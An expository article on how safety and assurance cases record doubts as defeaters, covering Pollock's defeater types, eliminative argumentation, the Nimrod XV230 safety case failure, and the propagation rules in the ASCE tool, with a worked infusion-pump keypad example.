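# Defeaters in safety cases and eliminative argumentation

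## What a safety case argues, and where it can go wrong

A safety case uses evidence and step-by-step reasoning to argue that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. The system might be a reactor, a railway, an aircraft or a drug pump. The more general term is "assurance case", which also covers properties such as security and reliability. Since about 2012, some researchers who study safety cases have also worked on how a case should record the reasons for doubting it.

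*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares an assurance case to a case in court. In court, a lawyer has to explain to the jury why evidence such as fingerprints and witness testimony points to guilt or innocence. In an assurance case, the evidence is test results and analyses, and a written argument connects it to the conclusion.

### Who writes a safety case, and what depends on it

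At British nuclear sites, for example, the company that holds the site licence must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation assess it. The regulator's guide for those inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), describes a set of documents covering the site's hazards, the faults and accidents that could occur, and the reasonably practicable measures that would prevent or limit harm. A reader should be able to trace each safety claim through an argument to evidence.

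The company's permission to proceed depends on the safety case, which has to state what permission the company wants. The regulator expects a satisfactory case before a stage such as construction, commissioning, operation or decommissioning begins. But the guide puts another purpose first, which is that the case should give the company the information it needs to run the plant safely.

Operators of petrochemical facilities also submit safety cases to their regulator (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016). The US Food and Drug Administration requires one from manufacturers who want to sell infusion pumps, which deliver measured doses of a drug.

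Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the idea to a change in how governments thought about regulation. In 1972, a British committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Within a decade, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, though this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes offshore.

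Under the older, standards-based approach, a committee decided what evidence a developer must produce, often without recording why it thought that evidence was enough. Under a safety case regime, the developer chooses the evidence and has to explain why it is enough. This suits new kinds of systems, for which no standard yet exists, but it requires somebody to judge the explanation.

### The parts of the argument

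A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the system is acceptably safe to operate". The claim at the top of the case is usually too broad to test directly, so the people writing the case break it into subclaims, and break those down in turn, until each of the lowest ones can rest on evidence such as a test result, a design review or a record of use. An inference step connects each claim to the subclaims or evidence beneath it, in the form "if these things hold, then this claim holds".

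A claim's context defines its terms. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) gives the example of a safety case whose top claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". One context note defines "the pump" using a particular design document, a second defines "adequately safe" using guidance on reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, and a third defines "routine use" using the user's guide and a list of conditions the pump may treat. If any of these notes changed, the same claim could go from true to false.

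Early safety cases were long prose documents that readers struggled to follow. Rushby quotes three engineers who reported in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied before they could see its argument. This difficulty led to two diagram notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, rectangles hold claims, circles hold evidence, and parallelograms hold strategies, which are short notes on how a claim has been split up. Arrows run down from a claim to its support and can be read as "because". Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, uses different shapes, and its arrows run up from the support to the claim. CAE also puts more emphasis on written justification of each step, while GSN relies more on the structure of the whole argument.

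A safety case in either notation is an inductive argument, which means its evidence can strongly support the top claim but can't prove it, because nobody can test every path through a large program or foresee every condition of use.

### A keypad on a medical device

A small example comes from Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction*, a four-page paper of 2013. The device is notional. Its user types in settings by hand, a wrong setting could be dangerous, and one part of the case concerns mistakes that the keypad itself might cause. In outline, the GSN diagram contains the following:

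- **Claim:** entry errors caused by keypad design are mitigated.
  - **Strategy:** argue over the possible sources of such errors.
  - **Context:** the sources to consider are ambiguous key markings, several keys pressed at once, and key bounce, in which a single press registers as two.
  - **Subclaim:** the likelihood of pushing several keys simultaneously is acceptably low.
  - **Subclaim:** keypad markings are unambiguous.
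    - **Evidence:** the results of a design review, which found no ambiguities.
    - **Evidence:** logs showing no observed user errors.
  - **Subclaim:** the likelihood of keypad bounce is acceptably low.

The diagram develops only the subclaim about markings; the other two would need separate evidence. The argument is sensible as far as it goes. Experts looked at the keypad and found nothing confusing, people used it and made no recorded mistakes, and each finding makes the other a little more believable.

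Goodenough and colleagues observe that the diagram does not make explicit which doubts the claims and evidence are meant to remove, or where the argument might be weak. It also leaves out the top inference step, which is roughly that if the team has dealt with every design error it identified, then it has dealt with the entry errors that the keypad's design could cause. This step depends heavily on whether the team identified all the relevant design errors. For example, a key that sometimes fails to register a press would also cause entry errors, but the context note does not mention it. The diagram does not show whether the engineers considered that fault and dismissed it for good reasons or never thought of it.

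The evidence has similar gaps. A reader cannot tell whether the reviewers examined the current keypad or an earlier version, or how many people used the device to produce that clean log. A careful team may well have checked both, but the diagram doesn't prompt these questions, so a reviewer has to think of them unaided.

### Why a positive argument invites confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes and to pass over information that contradicts it. Critics of safety cases, probably most prominently the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, say that the usual practice encourages this bias because the authors start by presuming that the system is safe.

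A contrast in the 2012 report by Goodenough and colleagues helps explain how this could happen. Much of the theory of argument deals with choosing between rival hypotheses, as when a detective asks which of several suspects the evidence fits best. Evidence pointing to one suspect tends to weaken the case against another, so the detective has reason to look in more than one direction. In an assurance case, by contrast, engineers assert a single claim and then gather evidence to support it. An engineer asked to support "keypad markings are unambiguous" will find a review that reported no ambiguities, and once it is attached, the work looks finished.

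Timing can make this bias worse. Hawkins points out that developers often write the safety case after they have finished the system, when changing the design is expensive and there is pressure to show that it is safe. Rushby thinks the best protection is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. But a case written for one system gets far less scrutiny than an industry-wide standard, and may have no readers beyond its developers and the regulator.

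A positive claim at the top of a safety case is not necessarily a mistake. Hawkins words his insulin-pump claim positively and says this sets up a question for the team to investigate. His remedy is to change the process by adding a search for challenges after each new layer of the argument, and he sees no need for new notations. That seems a fair reply to the strongest version of the criticism, but it depends on somebody carrying out the search, and an ordinary finished GSN diagram doesn't show whether anyone did.

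### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct, most likely after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

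A safety case for the aircraft already existed. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team completed the third in 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, calls the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that proper skill, care and attention would have exposed the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

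The review found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards carried both labels, including H73, the fire risk at the duct. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The day after the review appeared, BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologised for them.

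"Safe anyway" is a very clear example of confirmation bias, but bias explains only part of what happened. Somebody had recorded hazard H73, and the people with the authority to resolve it either did not look at it or judged it badly. A format that kept open doubts in view might have made it harder to pass off the work as complete in 2004, but it would not have helped an adviser who never opened the reports.

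In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeated his review's list of shortcomings in military safety cases generally. One was that the safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argued that a platform was safe when they should have examined why its hazards might make it unsafe. He warned that GSN can lead to the same problem, since the goal at the top of the diagram is the conclusion everyone wants. He still called safety cases invaluable when properly used, and his review recommended keeping them but renaming them "Risk Cases", to draw attention to managing risk and away from assuming safety.

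### Toulmin's place for exceptions

The idea that an argument should include its own exceptions is older than these notations. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin complained that formal logic misrepresents how people reason in practice, where true premises often fail to guarantee the conclusion. His model has six parts, shown here in a slightly adapted version of one of his examples. The claim is that Harry is a British citizen, and the data are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant, which justifies inferring the claim from the data, is that people born in Bermuda are British citizens. The backing is whatever shows that the warrant is sound, in this case the nationality laws. A qualifier such as "presumably" marks how firmly the speaker can assert the claim. The rebuttals are the exceptions, such as Harry having since renounced his citizenship.

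Most of Toulmin's model fits the keypad example. The error-free user logs are the data, "keypad markings are unambiguous" is the claim, and the warrant is the unstated rule that if nobody made an error, the markings must be clear. The basic GSN symbols that Hawkins lists can represent all the supporting parts of the model, but they have no symbol for a rebuttal, the "unless" part. An extension to the notation adds one.

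Rushby calls Toulmin's influence on the field unfortunate. In his view, Toulmin had in mind contested subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not even agree on the premises, and to accommodate them he gave up the separation of reasoning from subject matter that makes logic useful. Rushby wants the steps between claims to be strictly deductive and all uncertainty to be confined to the evidence. But he also recommends deliberately searching for reasons why each step might fail, and compares these reasons to the hazards of a physical system.

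Later writers on argument call Toulmin's rebuttal a defeater. In a safety case, a defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Eliminative argumentation supports a claim by listing such reasons and showing that each is false.

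## Three ways to attack an argument: rebutting, undercutting and undermining

The term "defeater" and the usual way of sorting defeaters into kinds both come from philosophy. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) trace the term to the philosopher John Pollock, who published on the subject from 1967 onwards. (Assurance 2.0 is their method for writing assurance cases.) Pollock wanted to explain how people can reason well from evidence that falls short of proof.

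In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines someone who has seen several swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. This person then sees a black swan in Australia and has to give up the conclusion, but the premises are still true, because every swan seen earlier was white. Pollock calls this kind of reasoning defeasible. In deductive reasoning, by contrast, nobody can rationally reject the conclusion without also rejecting a premise. A defeater is information that can force someone to withdraw a defeasible conclusion, and Pollock recognises two kinds.

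A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. A black swan rebuts the conclusion that all swans are white, because its existence entails that they are not. A rebutting defeater doesn't have to prove the conclusion false, though. If an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, his report is also a rebutting defeater, even though ornithologists sometimes make mistakes.

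An undercutting defeater attacks the inference without giving any reason to think that the conclusion is false. Suppose that Simon, who is very reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert did say that some swans aren't white, and he may have been right by accident, but his word is no longer a good reason to believe it. Pollock describes an undercutting defeater as a reason to believe that, as things stand, the premises could be true and the conclusion false.

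Rebutting works in both directions. Herbert's report is a reason to doubt that all swans are white, and the white swans are a reason to doubt his report. If two reliable people enter a windowless room and disagree about whether it is raining outside, Pollock thinks the people in the room should believe neither. Undercutting works in only one direction, since Herbert's opinion about swans is no reason to doubt Simon's opinion about Herbert.

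### Doubts about the evidence

Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) adapted Pollock's distinction to assurance cases in a 2012 report. They write a typical step in an argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim and the remaining letters are defeaters. The dots are part of the formula because nobody can list all the exceptions.

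Eliminative argumentation adds a third kind of defeater to Pollock's two, the undermining defeater, which attacks a premise. It is credited to Henry Prakken, who in 2010 published a framework for structured argumentation, the study of arguments built from premises and inference rules. Pollock had little need for it, because he takes only perceptions as given. Almost every premise in his system is the conclusion of an earlier inference, so an attack on the premise is an attack on that inference. In a safety case, though, the lowest-level premises are test reports and review results that engineers bring in ready-made, and a reviewer needs some way to challenge them.

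The SEI paper of 2013 illustrates all three kinds with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird", which relies on the rule that if X is a bird, X can fly. Goodenough and colleagues give one defeater of each kind:

- Rebutting: Tweety is a penguin, so the conclusion is false.
- Undermining: Tweety is a bat, so the premise is false. (The conclusion is probably still true, since bats fly.)
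- Undercutting: Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is a juvenile. The premise is true, but a young bird may or may not be able to fly yet.

The SEI's 2012 report defines a rebutting defeater more strictly than Pollock does, as a condition under which the claim is always false. For example, if Harry, the man born in Bermuda, has renounced his citizenship, he is definitely no longer British. If his parents were both foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda, that only undercuts the argument, because he could have become British later by living in the United Kingdom. Herbert's fallible report about swans would be a rebutting defeater under Pollock's definition, but not under the SEI's.

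Goodenough (2015), one of the three SEI authors, gives a software example in his presentation *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*. The claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, which he defines as a probability of failure below 0.001 each time someone calls on it. The evidence is that static analysis, which checks the code without running it, found no coding errors. An undermining defeater is that the analysis missed errors it should have found, perhaps because somebody used the tool incorrectly or left out part of the code. An undercutting defeater is that the system has other kinds of errors that static analysis can't detect, such as timing errors or mistakes in the requirements.

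Goodenough's rebutting defeater is that the code contains statically detectable errors. This doesn't quite fit the strict definition, because a program can contain a coding error and still fail less than once in a thousand demands. Goodenough and his SEI colleagues seem to use "rebutting" for any direct reason to doubt a claim, which is closer to Pollock's usage.

### What to do when a defeater is true

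If a rebutting defeater of the top claim is true, the system is not safe for the stated use. If an undercutting or undermining defeater is true, the system may still be safe, but the argument has not shown that it is. This difference affects what the developer should do next.

If a rebutting defeater is true, the developer can either fix the system or change the claim, according to the 2012 report. Suppose a system occasionally fails at low temperatures. The developer can redesign it to work in the cold, or tell users not to operate it below freezing and reword the claim to match. Rewording is legitimate, but it makes users partly responsible for safety, so someone should ask whether they will follow the instruction.

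A team needs better evidence to answer an undermining defeater. If the static analysis left out part of the code, the team should run it again on all of the code. To answer an undercutting defeater, the team needs to repair the inference, usually by adding what was missing. In the same example, the team could add timing tests and a review of the requirements, and then argue from all of these results together. It could also make a weaker claim that the original evidence supports.

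Goodenough and colleagues argue that it is irrelevant whether a defeater would make the claim false, since the purpose of their method is only to remove reasons for doubt. That seems right for a regulator deciding whether to give permission, who should probably refuse in either case, but less right for the engineers, who need to know whether to redesign a keypad or repeat a review.

Undercutting and undermining defeaters can still be signs of real danger, not just problems with the paperwork. BAE Systems left the Nimrod's hazard H73 "Open" and "Unclassified", which meant only that nobody had yet shown the risk to be acceptable, but the aircraft was in fact dangerous.

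The position of a claim in the case also matters. Suppose that users misread the keypad markings. This rebuts the subclaim "keypad markings are unambiguous", but it doesn't prove that the device is unsafe, because a confirmation screen might catch the wrong entries. For the claim above it, the rebutted subclaim is a failed premise. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, therefore treat the higher claim as unsupported rather than false.

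### Doubts that fit more than one label

Some realistic doubts are harder to classify than those in the Tweety example. In the keypad case, one piece of evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities. Goodenough and colleagues list "the reviewed design is not the current design" as an undermining defeater of this evidence, but the right label depends on how the premise is worded. If the premise is just "a review found no ambiguities", it is true, and the doubt is undercutting because the weak point is the inference from an old keypad to the new one. If the premise is "a review of the current keypad found no ambiguities", it is false, and the undermining label is correct.

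The other piece of evidence is a set of logs showing no user errors. In the SEI example, the doubt is that there were too few user trials to expose every ambiguity. This is a clear case of undercutting, because the logs can be accurate and still be weak evidence that the markings are clear. (A doubt about whether the logs are accurate would be undermining.) However, the obvious response is to gather more evidence by running more trials. So the label shows an engineer where the weakness is, but it doesn't always determine the remedy.

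Two of the SEI examples give different labels to nearly the same doubt. The 2013 paper lists atypical usage conditions as an undercutting defeater for the keypad logs. In his presentation, Goodenough uses the label "undermining" for doubts about whether a set of tests is a random sample of realistic operation. Both labels are defensible, because the test evidence includes an assertion that the tests are a random sample, and doubting that assertion attacks the evidence itself. The keypad logs include no such assertion, so doubt about how typical they are can only attack the inference.

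Assurance 2.0 also draws the line between rebutting and undercutting differently. When an author splits a claim into cases, the method calls for a sideclaim, a claim that must hold for the step to work, such as "these are the only cases to consider". A reviewer who suspects that the author overlooked a case can then rebut the sideclaim. In the SEI version of the keypad argument, the equivalent doubt is that the team has not identified all the relevant design errors, and it counts as undercutting because it contradicts no stated claim. In general, the more assumptions authors state as claims, the fewer doubts count as undercutting.

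A practical trial also found the labels hard to apply. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, took an assurance case for an infusion pump, developed at Kansas State University, whose safety part contained more than 600 elements, 96 of them claims. They planned for one person to review it and another to check the results independently. The reviewer had a list of five types of defeater, which kept rebutting and undermining but divided undercutting into three:

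- The inference rule is not valid.
- The rule is valid and the premises are true, but together they do not justify the claim.
- The rule does not apply in this situation.

The reviewer found 127 defeaters but soon stopped using the list as a checklist, because it was too general and an unguided search worked better. Assigning the types was also "problematic", especially for doubts about inference rules. For example, a scenario in which a claim fails looks like a rebuttal at first, but the underlying fault may be an inference rule that is incomplete for the context. Splitting undercutting into three types probably made the task harder too. This was a single review of a draft that deliberately omitted some evidence and explained few of its inference rules, so it can't show how often reviewers would disagree about a finished case.

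For most purposes, reviewers need to agree on exactly what is in doubt and what would settle it, even if they don't agree on the label. Two people can disagree about whether an outdated review undermines or undercuts the argument and still agree that someone should review the current keypad. Bloomfield and colleagues don't use the three labels in their diagrams, where a defeater can point at any part of the argument. The labels are still useful as reminders to question the claim, the evidence and the inference separately.

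The one disagreement reviewers do have to settle is whether the doubt, if true, would make the claim false. If a log contains real user errors and the team files the problem under "too few trials", the team may collect more data when it should be changing the keypad. Researchers who count the kinds of defeater across many cases also need consistent labels.

### Hazards, assurance deficits, fallacies and counter-evidence

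Several other terms used in safety cases overlap with "defeater", including "hazard". A hazard is a way the system could harm people, while a defeater is a reason to doubt the safety argument. For example, an insulin pump can push a patient's blood sugar dangerously low, which is a hazard. "The alarm tests used an old version of the software" is a defeater. Outdated tests can't hurt anyone directly, but they might leave a hazard uncontrolled without anyone noticing.

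Bloomfield and colleagues say that a defeater is to an argument what a hazard is to a system, and that looking for defeaters may turn up hazards nobody had considered. The boundary between defeaters and hazards is not completely sharp. Goodenough gives the presence of a hazard as an example of a rebutting defeater for a claim of safety, while Bloomfield and Rushby say that a defeater is more properly a hazard if dealing with it means changing the system. However, a hazard alone doesn't make a safety claim false. Every insulin pump could give too much insulin. The safety case is an argument that the design keeps this risk acceptably low, and the defeater is the statement that the design fails to do so.

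An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. The term comes from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, which gives the example of a program that should always return a value but that nobody has analysed for infinite loops. The missing analysis is the deficit, and the corresponding defeater is the statement "the code contains an infinite loop", which is either true or false. Doing the analysis would close the gap even if it proved the defeater true. The 2012 SEI report treats assurance deficits and defeaters as roughly equivalent, which works well while the doubt is unresolved. The two differ once someone has shown that a defeater is true, because the problem is then no longer a lack of knowledge.

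A logical fallacy is a mistake in the form of the reasoning, whatever the subject. One example is denying the antecedent, as when someone accepts that a system is safe if all its hazards are under control, and concludes that it is unsafe because one hazard is not. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the rule covers only the case where all the hazards are under control. A reviewer who notices a fallacy can record it as an undercutting defeater, but most undercutting defeaters involve no fallacy. For example, it is reasonable to infer from clean user logs that a device's markings are clear, until somebody learns that only three people used the device.

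Counter-evidence is evidence that contradicts a claim. A defeater is a doubt, and counter-evidence helps to show that the doubt is justified. An engineer can write down the defeater "Users make errors because of ambiguous markings" before the first trial, and a log that records such an error is counter-evidence. Hawkins gives the example of a claim that a system cannot fail in a certain way when it has already done so. Counter-evidence can also bear on an inference or on other evidence, as Goodenough points out. It can be challenged too, since the reported error may turn out not to have been an error. If the error was real, the developer can fix the system, restrict the claim, or accept the finding and have less confidence in the claim.

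### Keeping the doubts in a separate argument

Defeaters are one way to organise doubts about a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues propose another, which divides the case into two linked arguments. The safety argument covers only the hazards and what the system does about them, and everything in it must have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the safety argument, and it covers questions about test procedures, tools and staff competence.

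Small black squares on the lines of the GSN diagram, called assurance claim points, connect the two. Each square marks something that the safety argument takes for granted, which can be an inference, a piece of context such as a list of hazards, or the use of some evidence. At each point, the confidence argument has to show three things:

- There are grounds for believing the assertion.
- The authors have identified the remaining gaps in knowledge.
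- Those gaps are too small to cause concern.

For example, a safety argument might use stress tests as evidence that a component can withstand its expected loads. The square on the line between the tests and the claim leads to an argument that this type of test is adequate for the claim and that the testers followed the procedure. In SEI terms, doubting that the method is adequate would be undercutting, and doubting that the tests were done properly would be undermining. Both doubts belong at the same square, so nobody has to decide which label applies.

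The main benefit of the separation is that the safety argument stays short enough to follow. Hawkins and colleagues complain that people who write single, combined arguments include anything that might bear on safety, often "just in case". These arguments become long and rambling, which makes important gaps hard to see. Hawkins and colleagues connect this with the problems Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod review. Hawkins keeps the separation in his more recent method, but asks for confidence arguments only at the points where a reader needs them. According to Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, the US Food and Drug Administration also recommends that manufacturers include a separate confidence argument.

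The main drawback is that a reader has to move between two documents to judge a single step. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński argue that confidence depends heavily on context, since a test method that works well for one software module may be inadequate for another that runs several processes at once. They therefore attach a short "rationale" to each step of the main argument and put the reasons for confidence in the step under that rationale. Their software can display the safety argument, the confidence argument or both together. They acknowledge that the position of a black square shows what kind of assertion is in question, whereas their own diagrams don't show the type of defeater.

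Separating the confidence argument also creates a risk that busy readers will look only at the safety argument, which seems cleaner without the doubts. A confidence argument can suffer from confirmation bias, because its authors set out to show that confidence is sufficient. Goodenough and colleagues kept the separate argument in their 2012 report but changed its content. Its top claim is that the authors have eliminated all the defeaters at that point in the safety case, so they must write down specific reasons for doubt before claiming any confidence.

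## How a defeater is recorded and what it does to the claims above it

Assurance 2.0 puts doubts about a safety case in the same diagram as the argument, whereas a separate confidence argument keeps them in a second document. Engineers draw this diagram in ASCE (the Assurance and Safety Case Environment), an editor from Adelard. Clarissa, a research project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, added tools to ASCE for checking the finished argument.

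In the diagram, claims are blue ovals and defeaters are red ovals. Each defeater contains a statement, such as "the team overlooked a design error", and an arrow points from it to whatever is in doubt, which can be a claim, a piece of evidence, the explanation of an argument step, or another defeater. Ordinary claims can connect to other claims only through an argument step. Bloomfield and colleagues relax this rule for defeaters because they see most defeaters as commentary on the argument, not as steps in it. They recommend drawing a defeater beside its target, with support for the defeater underneath, so that readers can tell the objections from the main case.

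A defeater can start out vague. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example "I think there's something missing here", and they call a defeater that nobody has investigated yet a "doubt". Somebody must eventually dismiss the doubt or make it more specific. In the keypad case, "I don't trust this list" might become "other design errors exist", and then "the keypad sometimes fails to register a press". The investigator then builds a subcase under the defeater, a small argument with its own claims and evidence about whether the defeater is true.

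One sentence in an oval leaves out a lot of useful information. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends also recording why someone raised the defeater, what they were assuming, and how much damage it could do to the argument. For the missed key presses, the reason might be that the context note doesn't mention them, and the assumption might be that users don't check the display after each key. The potential impact is large, because a missed zero turns a dose of 10 into a dose of 1. If the designers later add a beep for each registered press, a reviewer can see from the recorded assumption that the defeater needs to be reassessed.

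### From doubt to resolution

Bloomfield and colleagues call a defeater "refuted" if its subcase shows that it is false. The original argument then stands unchanged, even if the refuted defeater stays in the diagram, where it may help a later reader who has the same worry. ASCE can hide refuted defeaters from readers who find them distracting.

If a sound subcase shows that the defeater is true, the defeater is "sustained", and the team has to revise the argument and possibly the system. One way to repair a system is to add a runtime monitor, which detects the dangerous condition during operation and masks it. After the revision, the team can mark the defeater as "addressed", and ASCE then treats the defeater and its subcase as a comment. This comment can be hard to understand, because it describes a fault in an argument that has since changed. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest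 adding a note about the original problem and its solution. Alternatively, the team can rewrite the subcase to show why the defeater is false for the new version.

Some defeaters are true, or impossible to refute, but too minor to justify a change. The team can accept such a defeater as a residual doubt, with a written justification that considers its likelihood and impact.

Bloomfield and colleagues call a case "open" while any defeater is active or any claim lacks support. They expect defeaters to be active only while people are writing or examining the case. A finished case should have no active defeaters, though it may have many inactive ones that serve as commentary.

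### The rules for true, false and unsupported

Each claim and each defeater in the diagram has one of three values. "True" and "false" have their usual meanings, and "unsupported" means that the argument hasn't settled the matter. The values start at the bottom of the diagram and spread upwards:

- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- An assumption, which the team has marked and justified as one, is true.
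- A claim that comes from another safety case keeps the value it had there, or is unsupported if it had none.
- A residual doubt that the team has accepted is false.

An accepted doubt gets the value "false", even though the team accepted it because it could be true. The value only makes the doubt behave like a refuted defeater, so that it no longer blocks anything. The top claim can therefore have the value "true" in a case with several accepted doubts, and a reader has to look for them separately.

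Evidence reaches the argument in two steps. Suppose the evidence is a report of the keypad design review. The claim directly above the report only describes it: "the review found no ambiguities". Bloomfield and colleagues call this the measured claim, and it counts as true as long as the evidence is present. Above it is the useful claim, "keypad markings are unambiguous". Its value depends on how well the evidence distinguishes clear markings from ambiguous ones. A confirmation measure can help the team judge this, for example one from the statistician I. J. Good:

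log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here, P(E | C) is the probability of evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if C is false. Suppose reviewers would report no ambiguities 90% of the time if the markings were clear, and 10% of the time if they weren't. The ratio is 9, its logarithm is well above zero, and the useful claim is true. If careless reviewers would report no ambiguities 80% of the time even when the markings were bad, the ratio falls to about 1.1, its logarithm is close to zero, and the useful claim is unsupported. A strongly negative logarithm means that the evidence contradicts the claim, which is then false. Teams don't need exact numbers to use the measure, because they mainly need to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were wrong.

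Above the evidence, a claim is true if all its subclaims and any sideclaim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported. Even a false subclaim only makes the claim above it unsupported, because to infer more would be to deny the antecedent. (There is an exception in logic, where the subclaims are exactly equivalent to the claim above, but ASCE doesn't apply it because it doesn't interpret the wording of claims.)

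An ordinary defeater affects the claim it points to. If it points to a piece of evidence or an explanation, it affects the claim directly above that. The rules are short:

- If the defeater is false, it has no effect.
- If the defeater is true, the affected claim is unsupported.
- If the defeater is unsupported, which includes every doubt that nobody has investigated, the affected claim is also unsupported.

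These rules override any support the claim already has. Each claim needs all the claims beneath it to be true, so one unsupported claim makes every claim on the path above it unsupported, including the top claim.

A true defeater makes the claim "unsupported" rather than false, because it may only be an undercutting or undermining defeater. ASCE can't determine from the wording whether a defeater contradicts a claim or only weakens the argument for it, and "unsupported" is safe in both cases. If a defeater is the strict negation of a claim, the team can mark it as an exact defeater, and different rules then allow the claim to become false.

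The drawback is that "unsupported" can mean either that the claim's argument has a proven flaw or that nobody has looked at a doubt about it yet. A reader has to check the value of the defeater itself to find out which. The meaning also depends on how the top claim is worded. "Unsupported" means the team has more work to do if the claim is "the device is safe", but it means practically the same as "false" if the claim is "this argument establishes that the device is safe".

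ASCE treats every argument step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, and it has no box for reviewers to tick once they are satisfied with a step. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this because a defeater records the reason for an objection, which a blank tick box doesn't. But a case nobody has reviewed can then look just like one that reviewers examined and found no fault with. Rushby's earlier proposal, described in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (2013), had the opposite default, where a premise counted only once a reviewer had accepted the evidence for it. Under ASCE's default, old defeaters may be the only sign in the diagram that anyone looked for problems, which is a good reason to keep them.

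### The keypad case, step by step

In Assurance 2.0, the claim "entry errors caused by keypad design are mitigated" would rest on three subclaims, about simultaneous presses, ambiguous markings and key bounce. It would also need the sideclaim "these are the only design errors to consider". Suppose the team has good evidence for the three subclaims and records the sideclaim as an assumption, with a note that the engineers agreed on the list at a design meeting. Suppose also that the keypad claim supports the top claim "the device is acceptably safe" and that the rest of the case is complete.

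A reviewer now attaches the doubt "other design errors exist" to the sideclaim. This table shows what happens next:

| Part of the case | Before the doubt | Doubt raised | Doubt sustained | Doubt refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeater: other design errors exist | absent | unsupported | true | false |
| Sideclaim: these are the only design errors to consider | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
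| The three subclaims | true | true | true | true |
| Keypad claim: entry errors are mitigated | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| Top claim: the device is acceptably safe | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |

The top claim is already unsupported, even though the reviewer has produced no evidence. The three subclaims keep their values because the doubt gives no reason to distrust the evidence about markings or bounce.

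Suppose a test then shows that the keypad sometimes misses a press. The defeater becomes true, and nothing else in the table changes. The team should add a fourth subclaim about missed presses and may have to redesign the keypad to make that subclaim true. Once the team has revised the case and marked the defeater as addressed, the sideclaim and the claims above it can become true again.

An ordinary defeater isn't enough to refute the doubt, because a true one makes its target unsupported, not false. Suppose the team answers "Other design errors exist" with a second defeater, "the reviewer has no example of another design error". This may well be true, but it would only leave the first defeater unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the sideclaim. This is reasonable, since a reviewer's lack of examples doesn't show that the list is complete.

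To reach the last column of the table, the team needs to show that the defeater is false. It could attach an exact defeater, "no other design errors exist", and support it with new work, such as a systematic failure analysis of the keypad and a search of incident reports for similar devices. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against chains in which a claim A is followed by "not A" and then "not not A", because in logic this only leads back to A. The exact defeater here comes close to that, but the new evidence under it makes it worthwhile. It might be simpler to put the failure analysis directly under the sideclaim, in place of the assumption, and keep the defeater as a comment explaining why the analysis is there.

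### The same rules as a logic program

Clarissa can also translate a safety case into a logic program, which is a list of facts and rules that a solver uses to work out what follows. It uses a form of logic programming called answer set programming and a solver called s(CASP). With shortened names, the disputed part of the keypad case takes three lines:

```
errors_mitigated :- presses_ok, markings_ok, bounce_ok, only_these_errors.
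only_these_errors :- -other_errors_exist.
-other_errors_exist :- no_other_errors_exist.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and the minus sign means "it is false that". The lines represent, in order, the argument step, the assumption with its defeater, and the refutation of the defeater.

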